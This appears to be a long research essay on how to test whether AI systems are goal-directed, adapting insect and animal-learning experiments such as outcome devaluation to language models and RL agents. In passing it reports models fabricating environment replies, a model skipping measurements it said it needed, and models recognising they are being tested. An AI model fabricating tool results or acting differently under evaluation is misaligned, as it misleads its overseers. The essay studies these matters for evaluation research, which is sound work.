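In one task, a language model has to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues also asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it can measure. They added the errors from this simpler task to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, and calculated which two blocks the model would have chosen if it had measured as carefully as it could. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the average.

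Suppose there are four blocks. Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17 cm. If a model's measuring errors would limit it to 16.8 cm and its towers actually average 16.35 cm, its score is

(16.35 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.75

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Besides the tower task, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible, and build such towers despite random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. They also had to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

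Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have reached it. The shortfall was clearest when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

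The longer task also requires a longer conversation, which can make a language model less accurate. Everitt and colleagues checked for this effect by leading the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves, so length was not the main problem.

The models ranked in much the same order across the four tasks, and in a similar order in a test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. But persistence is hard to interpret in a language model. Everitt and colleagues note that models can get stuck repeating an output, so a model that keeps repeating a measurement may be in a loop rather than determined. The forty visits Fabre's wasp made to its burrow are hard to interpret for the same reason.

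Most insect experiments leave open whether an animal failed to act because it lacked the ability. Smith had to infer from the length of his wasps' legs why they didn't repair a hole, whereas Everitt and colleagues could test ability separately. But a score of 1 would not show that an action is goal-directed in Heyes and Dickinson's sense. A model with a fixed habit of measuring every block five times would score close to 1, because it would measure just as well in both tasks. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model trained to keep its answers short may be pursuing brevity at the expense of the tower.

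The study's closest equivalent to devaluation was a change of instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse when the experimenters told it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". It did better when they told it to "really go for it", though still not as well as its abilities allowed. The first instruction makes the outcome sound worthless, but it also suggests not trying, so the model may only have been following that suggestion.

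Everitt and colleagues ran the models in March and April 2025. They tried some "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but couldn't score them because the models often made up the environment's replies. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, using both behavioural tests and recordings from inside the model. They gave it a text picture of a grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, which it had to reach one move at a time. The model tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

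The model made the best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It never made a bad move on open grids, but chose well only 67% of the time on the most maze-like ones. Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. It therefore had no strong preference for, say, moving right or finding goals near the top.

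This test only partly resembles the perturbation tests on insects. When experimenters put an ant on stilts or shift the bar in front of a fly, the animal has already started its journey, and its response reveals what it has stored. GPT-OSS-20B was given each altered grid as a new problem, with the goal visible. The test is more like training some mealworms to turn left and others to turn right, which also guards against a built-in preference for one side.

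A program could pass this test by perceptual feedback, always moving to the free square nearest the goal. It would do perfectly in open grids and badly in mazes. GPT-OSS-20B showed roughly the same pattern, so it would help to know how much better the model did than this program.

The tests with keys are more revealing, because the model sometimes had to go somewhere else before heading to the goal. In one type of grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. A second type had the key but no door. A third had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and Arghal and colleagues compared it with the same grid without the key.

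| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equal paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two equal paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

The second grid resembles the test suggested for the ball-rolling bees, in which a ball is already fixed under the ring. GPT-OSS-20B usually left the useless key alone, so it was not simply collecting every key it saw. It could still have been following the rule "if there is a door, get the key". Testing it with an open door, or with a door beside the path instead of across it, would show whether it gets the key only when a locked door blocks its way.

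The 17% is harder to explain by the goal in the instructions. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides that goal. If so, the key attracts the model somewhat as a cue paired with food attracts a chick, even when approaching it achieves nothing.

They also found that 75% of the model's non-optimal moves in the second grid went towards the key. However, under 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. In open space, about half of all random moves bring an agent closer to an object that lies diagonally from it.

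It is also unclear how strongly the key affected the choice between two equal paths. A model with no preference would take the key's path half the time, but GPT-OSS-20B might have favoured that path even without the key, and the published results don't give the share of keyless runs that followed it. The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 100 runs of each kind.

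All these grids were fully visible. Arghal and colleagues also hid each square until the model had come within three squares of it and had a clear view. The goal was then out of sight at first, as a nest is for a homing ant, and the model had to remember where it had already looked. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, backtracked for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. They repeated the test with GPT-5.1-Thinking, one of the most advanced models at the time. It avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes.

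Its written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the current position and hardly ever with past moves. Arghal and colleagues point to a lack of training on similar problems as the cause. They left hidden grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether failures there came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. They give no success rates for the informal test with hidden grids, and several stronger models have appeared since.

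### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues used probes to find out what GPT-OSS-20B represented. A probe is a small, separate program trained to predict something, such as the position of the goal, from the numbers inside a larger model. If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, those numbers contain the information in some form.

The best probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares from the model's state just before it began to reason. It was good at finding the approximate positions of the model and the goal, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids, but it was poor at finding walls. A simpler probe that could only compute weighted sums did much worse, at 39% on 11 × 11 grids, so the model's map of the grid is not in an easily readable form.

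The researchers then checked whether the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the model's own map, as read out by the probe. On average, 58% were, and the researchers concluded that many of the errors came from an imprecise map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is an attractive way to handle the capability confound because it judges an agent by what it seems to know.

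The evidence that the model acts on the map decoded by the probe is mixed, though. Its moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, by about 87% to 82.5%. If the model had been acting on that map, its moves should have fitted it better. Arghal and colleagues think the probe loses information by settling on a single position for the model and another for the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real grid, but a move is also more likely to match one of several maps. A fairer check would be to blur the real grid at random by the same amount and see how many of the model's errors that would appear to explain.

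Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. The best result for the first five moves together was 7.3%, from the state before reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right only 0.1% of the time (0.25^5), but paths through a grid often continue in a straight line, so a probe that detected only the first direction and repeated it five times would also beat random guessing. The results are good evidence that the model has information about its next move, but weaker evidence that it has a plan.

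It is also uncertain whether the model uses what the probes found. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal numbers with those from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had worked did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the numbers were replaced in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing everything the model has taken in about a grid is not very different from showing it another grid. The laser experiment on flies is much stronger evidence, because stimulating a particular group of cells gave the fly a new heading.

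### Foraging agents with no planner

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents in a world more like an insect's. The agents lived in a 96 × 96 grid but could see only the 9 × 11 area around them. They had to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators, and sleep when tired. Local supplies of cows ran out, so an agent had to leave a patch and come back later.

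Each agent was a neural network with 512 units that carried information from one step to the next. It learned by reinforcement, with rewards for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. It had no built-in planner or separate model of the world.

In arenas they had never visited, the trained agents first explored in widening loops, rather like lost ants, then travelled directly between patches they had found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed which patch an agent chose, using the information available 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches where they had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more cows. The network's connections didn't change during these tests, so the agents must have kept track of each arena in the activity of their units.

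The researchers could also use that activity to predict where an agent would be 50 to 100 steps later, and to work out where it had been 50 to 100 steps earlier. They describe this as evidence of planning, although the agents had no built-in planner. But the predictions were no better than chance unless the agents had also been trained to report their position relative to the starting point, which amounts to teaching them path integration. Agents without this training also did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

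An agent doesn't need a plan for its activity to predict its future position, either. These agents often went back to where they had started, so if an agent's activity shows that it is far to the east, it will probably soon be further west, whether or not it has decided to go there. A more convincing test would look for activity that indicates the next patch before the agent turns towards it, as the fly's activity indicated the edge of the odour.

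The agents would be good subjects for a devaluation test. The test could make cows harmful in a separate enclosure, then return the agent to a familiar arena to see whether it still heads for the patches where it used to find cows. With its connections fixed, however, an agent could only adjust if it had learned during training that foods can change. Feeding an agent until it is full would not be enough, because it has been full many times in training and could have learned separate responses for hunger and fullness. The same doubt applies to the crickets that drank their fill before the test.

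### Tests from the animal-learning laboratory

The two-step task, which psychologists designed for people, has the longest history in AI of any test of this kind. The player makes a choice that leads to one of two rooms, then makes a second choice there that may bring a reward. Suppose the left button leads to room X 70% of the time and to room Y otherwise, while the right button does the reverse. A player presses left, happens to land in room Y, and wins.

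A player that relies on stored values will now be more likely to press left, because pressing left came before a win. A player that computes values will notice that room Y is the good one. If Y is worth 1 and X is worth 0,

V(left) = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and V(right) = 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

so it should switch to the right. People usually do some of each.

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a written version of the task and concluded from its choices that it computed values. *CogBench* (2024) made the task one of its standard measures for language models, with 100 simulated players each making 20 rounds of choices. The task also requires memory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that a player has to connect the outcome with a choice made two steps earlier, and that people compute values less when something else occupies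 their working memory. A model may therefore fail the task because of a memory problem.

Passing a test is ambiguous too. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), researchers trained a network on many rounds of a two-step task, using an algorithm that has no model of the world. The network nevertheless behaved as though it were computing values. It may have learned to compute them, or it may have learned only the rule "switch after a win in the less likely room", which produces the same choices.

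Outcome devaluation has a similar gap. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), an agent could pass by storing a prediction of where each action eventually leads and multiplying it by the current value of those places. It would respond at once to a change in value, without looking ahead step by step. It would make mistakes if an experimenter changed the route, for instance by swapping what lay behind two doors further along, because its stored predictions would be out of date. This doesn't affect the goal criterion, but it means that passing the test doesn't show that an agent plans.

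*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an agent with both kinds of control, each in its own network. In the two-step task, one network learned to make the choices expected from computed values, while the other, simpler network behaved as if it had stored values. When the researchers removed the first network, the agent behaved more like the second. They had designed the agent to explain results from people and animals, so it shows that the two patterns can arise together in a machine, but not that they do so in agents built for other purposes.

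Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce unintended habits. *Bad Habits* (2023) compares the problem to flipping the light switch when leaving a room without checking whether the light is on. An agent that always follows the same route can come to rely on coincidences that hold only along that route, and go wrong when something forces it onto another. One of the paper's tests used a T-shaped maze with and without ice. The closest insect parallel is probably the homing ant that acted as if lost when experimenters put it down on its own outward route.

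Latent learning has also been tested in language models. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026), models that first explored without rewards and then trained with them ended up slightly better at mathematics problems, and at operating software through its graphical interface, than models that had rewards throughout. The paper compares the models that explored first to Tolman's rats, which explored a maze before there was food in it. But a better final score doesn't show whether the models learned what leads to what during exploration or just became readier to try different answers.

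The instrumental criterion has had one unusually well-controlled test. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe their own experiment on pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster than the other in all 16 pairs. If the dependence had no effect, the difference would go in the same direction in all 16 pairs only about once in 33,000 experiments.

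The link between action and reward therefore had a lasting effect on the models. No experiment has yet shown such an effect as clearly in an insect. But rewards that consistently favour the same actions may leave a network in a state from which it learns more easily, so the effect doesn't show that the models knew their actions had caused the rewards.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would give a language model reward signals without using text. As the model moved through a maze, the experimenter would alter its internal activity in a "positive" direction when it reached gold and a "negative" direction when it reached mould. The model would then go through the maze without these signals, to test whether it had learned to seek gold. If the signals were later swapped, it should start to seek mould instead.

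Schulz and Scheuber have also designed an outcome devaluation test for AI agents, though they have not run it. They would train two copies of an agent to respond to cues for a reward, one briefly and the other at length, then make the reward worthless and test both without feedback. The experimenter could tell the agent about the change or set the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it. The unannounced version is harder to arrange because, as the quinine experiments on bees showed, the agent must encounter the worthless reward without making the trained response.

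## What a pass or a failure would show in an AI system

A mealworm that dislikes apple backs away from it, which a language model can't do. The model's training data also probably includes a good deal about outcome devaluation tests, which a mealworm can't know about. Schulz and Scheuber only outline their devaluation test for AI agents, which they would use to study compulsive behaviour, and what a pass or a failure would mean depends on the details.

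### A devaluation test for a language model

Suppose a small language model operates a simulated console with three commands. ZOR produces a copper token, MIF produces a glass token and DUN produces nothing. The names are nonsense, so the model can't have read about them, and the experimenter changes their roles between runs. On each training trial the console blocks either ZOR or MIF, so the model practises both. Each token earns a point, and training makes the model more likely to repeat commands that earned a point.

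On a separate screen, tokens appear on their own and the model accepts or refuses them. At first it earns a point for accepting either kind. The experimenter can later use this screen to spoil one kind of token without involving the commands, just as the dish was used with the mealworms.

Training by reward usually adjusts only the words the model itself writes. The model could therefore get better at typing ZOR without learning that ZOR produces copper. To prevent this, the experimenter adds trials in which the model must predict which token a command will produce.

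The experimenter trains one copy of the model briefly and another, say, fifty times as much. The experimenter then duplicates each copy and devalues copper tokens for one duplicate and glass tokens for the other, so that accepting a devalued token loses a point. Unlike two groups of larvae, the duplicates in each pair are identical until this change.

For the test, the model returns to the console with all three commands working but no tokens or points. The experimenter has stopped all training and starts a new conversation for every trial, so every choice is a first choice, whereas each mealworm had only one first choice. The experimenter doesn't need to count choices and can instead read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, as Schulz (2026) did in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*.

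The table shows five possible results of the experiment. All the numbers are invented. Before the devaluation, every copy types ZOR 48% of the time, MIF 49% and DUN 3%. The results are for copies in which copper then lost its value.

| Invented result | ZOR / MIF / DUN after brief training (%) | ZOR / MIF / DUN after extended training (%) | Predicts the tokens correctly | Refuses copper | What it would show |
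|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 90 / 2 | 10 / 88 / 2 | 98% | 97% | The choice depends on current value, even after long practice |
| B | 8 / 90 / 2 | 46 / 51 / 3 | 98% | 97% | The choice depends on current value at first, then becomes a habit |
| C | 47 / 50 / 3 | 47 / 50 / 3 | 35% | 97% | The model doesn't know which command produces copper |
| D | 47 / 50 / 3 | 48 / 49 / 3 | 98% | 20% | Nothing yet, because copper has kept its value |
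| E | 34 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 34 / 33 | 40% | 60% | The devaluation phase has confused or damaged the model |

Result A would meet the goal criterion after both amounts of training. The devaluation index after brief training is (90 − 8) / (90 + 8) = 0.84. In result B, the index is also 0.84 after brief training, but it falls to (51 − 46) / (51 + 46) = 0.05 after extended training. The copies with extended training still hardly ever type DUN, so they aren't choosing at random. They keep typing the commands that used to earn something, which is positive evidence of a habit.

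In result C, the model can't act on the value of copper because it hasn't learned where copper comes from. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues excluded such cases in people, dropping 16 of their 123 students who had not learned which picture went with which reward. Schulz and Scheuber would keep them, because they want to separate two explanations of compulsive behaviour. If habits are too strong, the agent should ignore value only after extended training, and should still know what its actions produce, as in B. If goal-directed control is weak, training length should make little difference, and the agent should have a poor knowledge of what its actions produce, as in C.

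An experimenter who gets result A shouldn't conclude that the model can't form habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce stronger habits in people by training them for longer. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks, after either 2 or 33 practice trials with each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, and the students who had practised more were no more likely than the others to keep protecting that wrist. Devaluation tests of this kind may be bad at detecting habits in people. It would therefore be sensible to try the console test first on two simple programs, one that stores a value for each command and one that computes values, because if the test can't tell them apart, its results for a language model will mean very little.

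Even result A would not show that the model meets the instrumental criterion. The model may avoid typing ZOR because the word is linked with copper, much as a larva might avoid the feeling of turning left. A reversed console, on which typing either command runs the other, would test this. The model would first learn how the console works by practising with two unrelated commands. When it was then given ZOR and MIF, a model that merely avoids words linked with copper would type MIF, which would run ZOR and produce copper, while a model that has learned what its typing does would type ZOR.

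### Has the model learned this or read about it?

Textbooks describe devaluation experiments, so a language model might produce the expected result just by continuing the text as such descriptions usually do. Schulz and Scheuber call this explanation extrapolation from text. They reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found that none of the studies of models trained on text had ruled out this explanation with a test.

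They propose two controls. One is a "told copy", an untrained copy of the model that is given the training history in its prompt. Here the prompt would include which command produced which token, how often the copy had supposedly typed each command, and what happened to copper. The told copy would then face the same choices as the trained copies. The experimenter would first have to check, on another task, that the model can use a description like this, because a small model may not be able to.

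Suppose the trained copies give result B, typing ZOR 8% of the time after brief training and 46% after extended training. If the told copies, given matching histories in their prompts, type it 10% and 12% of the time (also invented numbers), reading about long practice doesn't produce the habit, so the training probably did. If they type it 10% and 45% of the time, the model may be imitating what it has read about habits. Even then, the trained copies would need some way to detect how much training they had received, since their prompt doesn't mention it.

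The match after brief training, 8% against 10%, is harder to interpret. Under Schulz and Scheuber's rule, such a result can't be distinguished from the effect of a description. The rule makes sense for their question, whether a machine shares a psychiatric process with people, but it seems too strict for goal-directedness. The told copy presumably avoids ZOR because it has read that ZOR produces copper and that copper loses points. Combining those two facts is roughly what the two criteria require. However, because of the match, the experimenter can't conclude that the reward training gave the model this ability.

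The other control is to have at least two models from other developers predict the result before the experiment, both for a person and for a model. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. The study therefore couldn't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or was continuing the text in a likely way.

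Forecasts are less informative when the history is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The forecasting models can't read the weights, so they have to rely on a summary of that history. They might well predict habits after extended training because textbooks describe that pattern, so a match would be weak evidence. But they would still be useful for checking the test itself. Given only the final prompt, with its nonsense words, they should do no better than chance at predicting whether the model will type ZOR or MIF. If they do better, the prompt contains clues to the answer.

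Measuring something that no textbook mentions may be a better way to distinguish trained copies from told ones. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which some people got a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person get one, and some were only told that the face meant a shock. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it flashed up too briefly to see consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock didn't react. Trained and told copies might likewise make the same choices but differ in, for example, how quickly they learn when ZOR starts to produce something else.

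### The other insect designs

**Interruption.** An experimenter can interrupt an AI agent by undoing or completing a step while it works. Suppose an agent repairs a fault in a program, runs the tests and writes a report. If the experimenter puts the fault back before the report is written, an agent whose goal is a working program should repair it again. But an agent that only reacts to what it finds would do the same, as Smith's mud wasps did when they rebuilt their broken funnels. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) reports that agents' final actions followed the decisive details of the current situation, and went wrong when the experimenters removed or scrambled those details. This is evidence against the agents following a fixed list of actions, but not against a reflex chain. A more demanding interruption would make the usual repair impossible, so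 that the agent has to get the program working another way.

Failing an interruption test is also ambiguous. An agent that reruns software tests after an unexplained change to a file is probably being sensible, even though it may look like Fabre's wasp reinspecting its burrow.

**Contingency degradation.** Schulz's experiments on control over rewards include one very close to this design. The models first learned to answer B and then A in a two-turn game. In each of eight pairs of identical copies, one copy earned a reward 90% of the time for that answer and 10% of the time for any other. Its twin got the same rewards whatever it answered. Starting with B also carried a small penalty. Over 4,096 plays, the copies whose answers affected their rewards gave the trained answer 99% of the time, compared with 15% for their twins.

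The learning rule explains why the twins stopped performing an action that no longer made a difference, so a learner with only stored values and no knowledge of cause and effect might be said to pass too. The rule strengthens answers that brought more reward than the others. Once the rewards arrived whatever the twins answered, the only consistent difference left was the penalty for starting with B. Fifty-eight per cent of the twins' answers were A followed by A, which avoids that penalty.

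The experiment is more useful as an example of what exact copies allow. The animal version pairs two different individuals. Schulz explains that rewards or shocks that depend on one animal's behaviour will always fit that animal better, and that testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias. Identical copies avoid it. Schulz could also add copies that had no reward learning at all. These later learned a new task about as fast as the copies that had received rewards they didn't control, which suggests that having control helped more than lacking it did harm.

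A related test avoids retraining the agent. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent's behaviour changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to act once the outcome was guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow without her.

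Ward and colleagues apply this to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the far end of the level kept running to the end when experimenters put the coin right in front of them, so getting the coin can't have been a sufficient reason for running there. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course. The first result is good evidence against a goal of getting the coin. The second is weaker evidence for such a goal, because an agent that steers towards any visible coin would also change course.

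The test can also give a plainly wrong answer. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. To check, an experimenter could word the user's claim in several ways, and also try sentences that mention the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it.

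**Displacement and detour tests** need an agent that isn't given its position at every step. If a grid world prints the agent's coordinates after each move, displacing the agent tests almost nothing. Simple programs can pass many navigation tests, so they should be run on the same tests for comparison. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a virtual laboratory with 900 test layouts for spatial and physical reasoning, makes this easy by supplying agents that move at random and agents that follow hand-written rules. An agent that beats those programs has probably stored something about its target, but it may still be indifferent to the target's value.

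In a hidden-target test, a beetle can no longer see the food, but a language model's prompt usually still contains everything the model has seen. A target can be missing from the latest image while its position is still recorded earlier in the prompt. To hide the target, the experimenter has to delete that record. A model with no other memory will then fail, and we learn nothing about its goals from that failure. The test works better on agents whose networks carry information from one step to the next, such as the foraging agents that learned to return to food patches.

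It is difficult to find a problem that is new to a language model. Köhler's chimpanzees and their boxes appear in many books, so a model that stacks boxes to reach a banana may be recalling the story. Problems built around objects with invented properties are safer. To check that the problem is new, the experimenter can search the training text, if the developer has published it, and ask other models to predict the solution. A success would then be good evidence of ability. To learn whether the agent knows what its solution is for, the experimenter also needs a version in which the usual solution is pointless, as in the bee test where a ball was already fixed under the flower.

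| Design | AI version | Main rival explanation | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Undo or complete a step during a task | The agent reacts to whatever it finds | Make the usual next step impossible | Detects rigid routines; weak evidence of a goal |
| Outcome devaluation | Spoil one of two rewards on a separate screen, then test without feedback | Extrapolation from text, or avoidance of a word | Told copy, nonsense commands, reversed console | Best test of the goal criterion |
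| Contingency degradation | Give the reward whatever the agent does, or guarantee the outcome | Stored values change during training; the new wording triggers another rule | Stop training before the test; vary the wording | Useful for the instrumental criterion, but easy to misread |
| Displacement and detour | Move the agent or block its route | Steering by sight, or a running sum of movements | Give simple programs the same test; withhold the agent's position | Can show a stored target, not its value |
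| Hidden target | Remove the target after the agent has seen it | The agent rereads its prompt | Delete the earlier text | Poor for most language models; better for networks with internal memory |
| Novel problem | A task with invented objects | The solution is in the training text | Forecasts, and a version in which the solution is pointless | Good test of ability, weak test of goals |

### Obedience, ability and mechanism

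People usually give a language model its goal in words, so critics may object that these tests measure obedience. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned bananas, but continued when the user mentioned apples instead. GPT-4 responded to whether the user had said the word, but only because the researchers had told it to pursue that outcome.

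This objection seems too demanding. A rat doesn't choose to be hungry, and neither criterion requires a goal to come from a particular source. The objection is more serious when the wording controls the action directly. An announcement that copper is now worthless is close to an instruction to stop typing ZOR, and a model could pass by following it. This is a good reason to use the version in which copper loses its value without any announcement. The final prompt in that version doesn't mention tokens or points, so the model has no instruction about them to follow.

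Whether models set goals for themselves as people do is a different question, because an agent can be bad at choosing goals and still pursue the ones it has. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose what to work on. People explored and gradually learned to achieve a range of goals, while most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or did surprisingly badly.

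A failure may also reflect a lack of ability. Besides checking what the model knows about the commands and the tokens, the experimenter should check whether it can combine two such facts, for example by stating both facts about a new pair of commands in the prompt and asking it to choose. If the model chooses well there but keeps typing ZOR, it can make the inference but has trouble using what it learned in training. If it fails there too, it might still have a strong goal of avoiding copper but be unable to work out how.

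*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that habit and goal-directed control may also produce an action together. In the console test, the devaluation might have weakened the link to ZOR directly, because training on one screen changes weights that the model also uses on the other. The experimenter can't distinguish these explanations by observing more choices and has to intervene inside the model.

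Schulz and Scheuber suggest silencing the pathway that leads directly from a cue to a response. Suppose the copies with extended training keep typing ZOR. If they begin to avoid it once the experimenter silences this pathway, a strong habit must have been overriding a working sense of what copper is worth. If they carry on typing it, that sense was probably weak to begin with. The prompt is the same before and after the silencing, so extrapolation from text can't explain a change in behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that the test requires a model whose habits and goal-directed choices use separate parts, and that current models are rarely divided so cleanly.

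The experimenter could also look for a difference in internal activity between two duplicates that differ only in which token lost its value, and copy it from one to the other during the test. If the preference between ZOR and MIF reversed while the model's predictions about the tokens stayed the same, the copied activity would represent the value and affect the choice. This would be the closest equivalent to moving a fly's goal with a laser. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also intervenes on sub-goals inside language models, and uses another language model to judge whether the resulting text fits the intended sub-goal. The console test would not require a judge, because the answer is one of three words.

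Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists this among the limits on what its alignment evaluations show.

### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

Some philosophers would say that no set of controls can make these tests show whether an AI system is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

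One of their reasons is that goals can always be made more specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want this piece, any cheese, just the protein in it, or to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be willing to wait. Each of these goals would lead to the same run through the maze, and no finite list of tests could rule out every alternative.

This is a good argument against finding *the* goal of an agent, but it has less force against a devaluation test, which checks whether a choice depends on the value of one named outcome. The experimenter can also make the outcome more specific when the difference matters. If spoiling copper tokens makes the model choose ZOR less often but spoiling copper coins doesn't, the choice depends on the value of the tokens rather than of copper in general. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, as with most properties that scientists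 measure.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every path is then equally good, so a score based on success can't distinguish searching from wandering. But the mealworms' maze held no apple during the test either, and their first choices were still informative.

Looking inside the system is also difficult, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This suggests that a universal sign of a goal may be hard to find, but they looked only at raw weights, not at the networks' activity or the effects of altering it. The console test avoids much of this problem because the experimenter compares duplicates of the same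 network.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point about agents that interact. If two mice want the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. The calculations soon become unmanageable. A single model at a console is much simpler than a group of agents working for several people, so a result from one may not carry over to the other. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings, which seems about right.

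*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an agent's past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new situation, even if the agent always chooses what it thinks best and has accurate beliefs about its training environment.

In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how patients do on each of two treatments. Doctors then start giving every patient another drug that fixes blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues write down two models of the disease, which agree on everything that anyone has observed so far. With blood pressure fixed, the expected success rates are:

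| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One model of the disease | 20% | 80% |
| The other model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose the second treatment if it relies on one model and the first if it relies on the other. Nobody could tell from its earlier decisions which model it relies on.

An observer can sometimes use an AI's past behaviour to rule out certain decisions under a new condition, and this is easier if that condition was already common in training. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The same is true if the AI has been pursuing an unknown goal of its own, unless the observer can assume something about how that goal relates to the one in the training data.

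These results are a reason to run experiments instead of relying on observation. Bellot and colleagues show that watching an agent in several altered environments narrows down what it might do next, and a devaluation test adds one such environment. The results also limit what a pass can show. If a model avoids ZOR because copper has lost its value, we learn how it makes that choice, but not what it will do with a company's email account.

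### A goal in one task and agency in a stronger sense

"Agency" often means more than goal-directed control of one action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale of purpose. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 keeps to a goal within a single context or for a short time. A language model could produce result A at the console and still drop its goal as soon as somebody distracted it.

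Starting a new conversation is a simple first test of whether a goal lasts. A goal that exists only in the prompt disappears with it. The console model's preference for glass would survive, because training has put it into the weights, but a preference that survives can still apply to only one task. Keeping to a goal over a long piece of work is harder. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), agents' goals can still drift, and distractions and accumulated errors can derail them. An agent that loses track of its goal after hours of work may have been goal-directed at every step.

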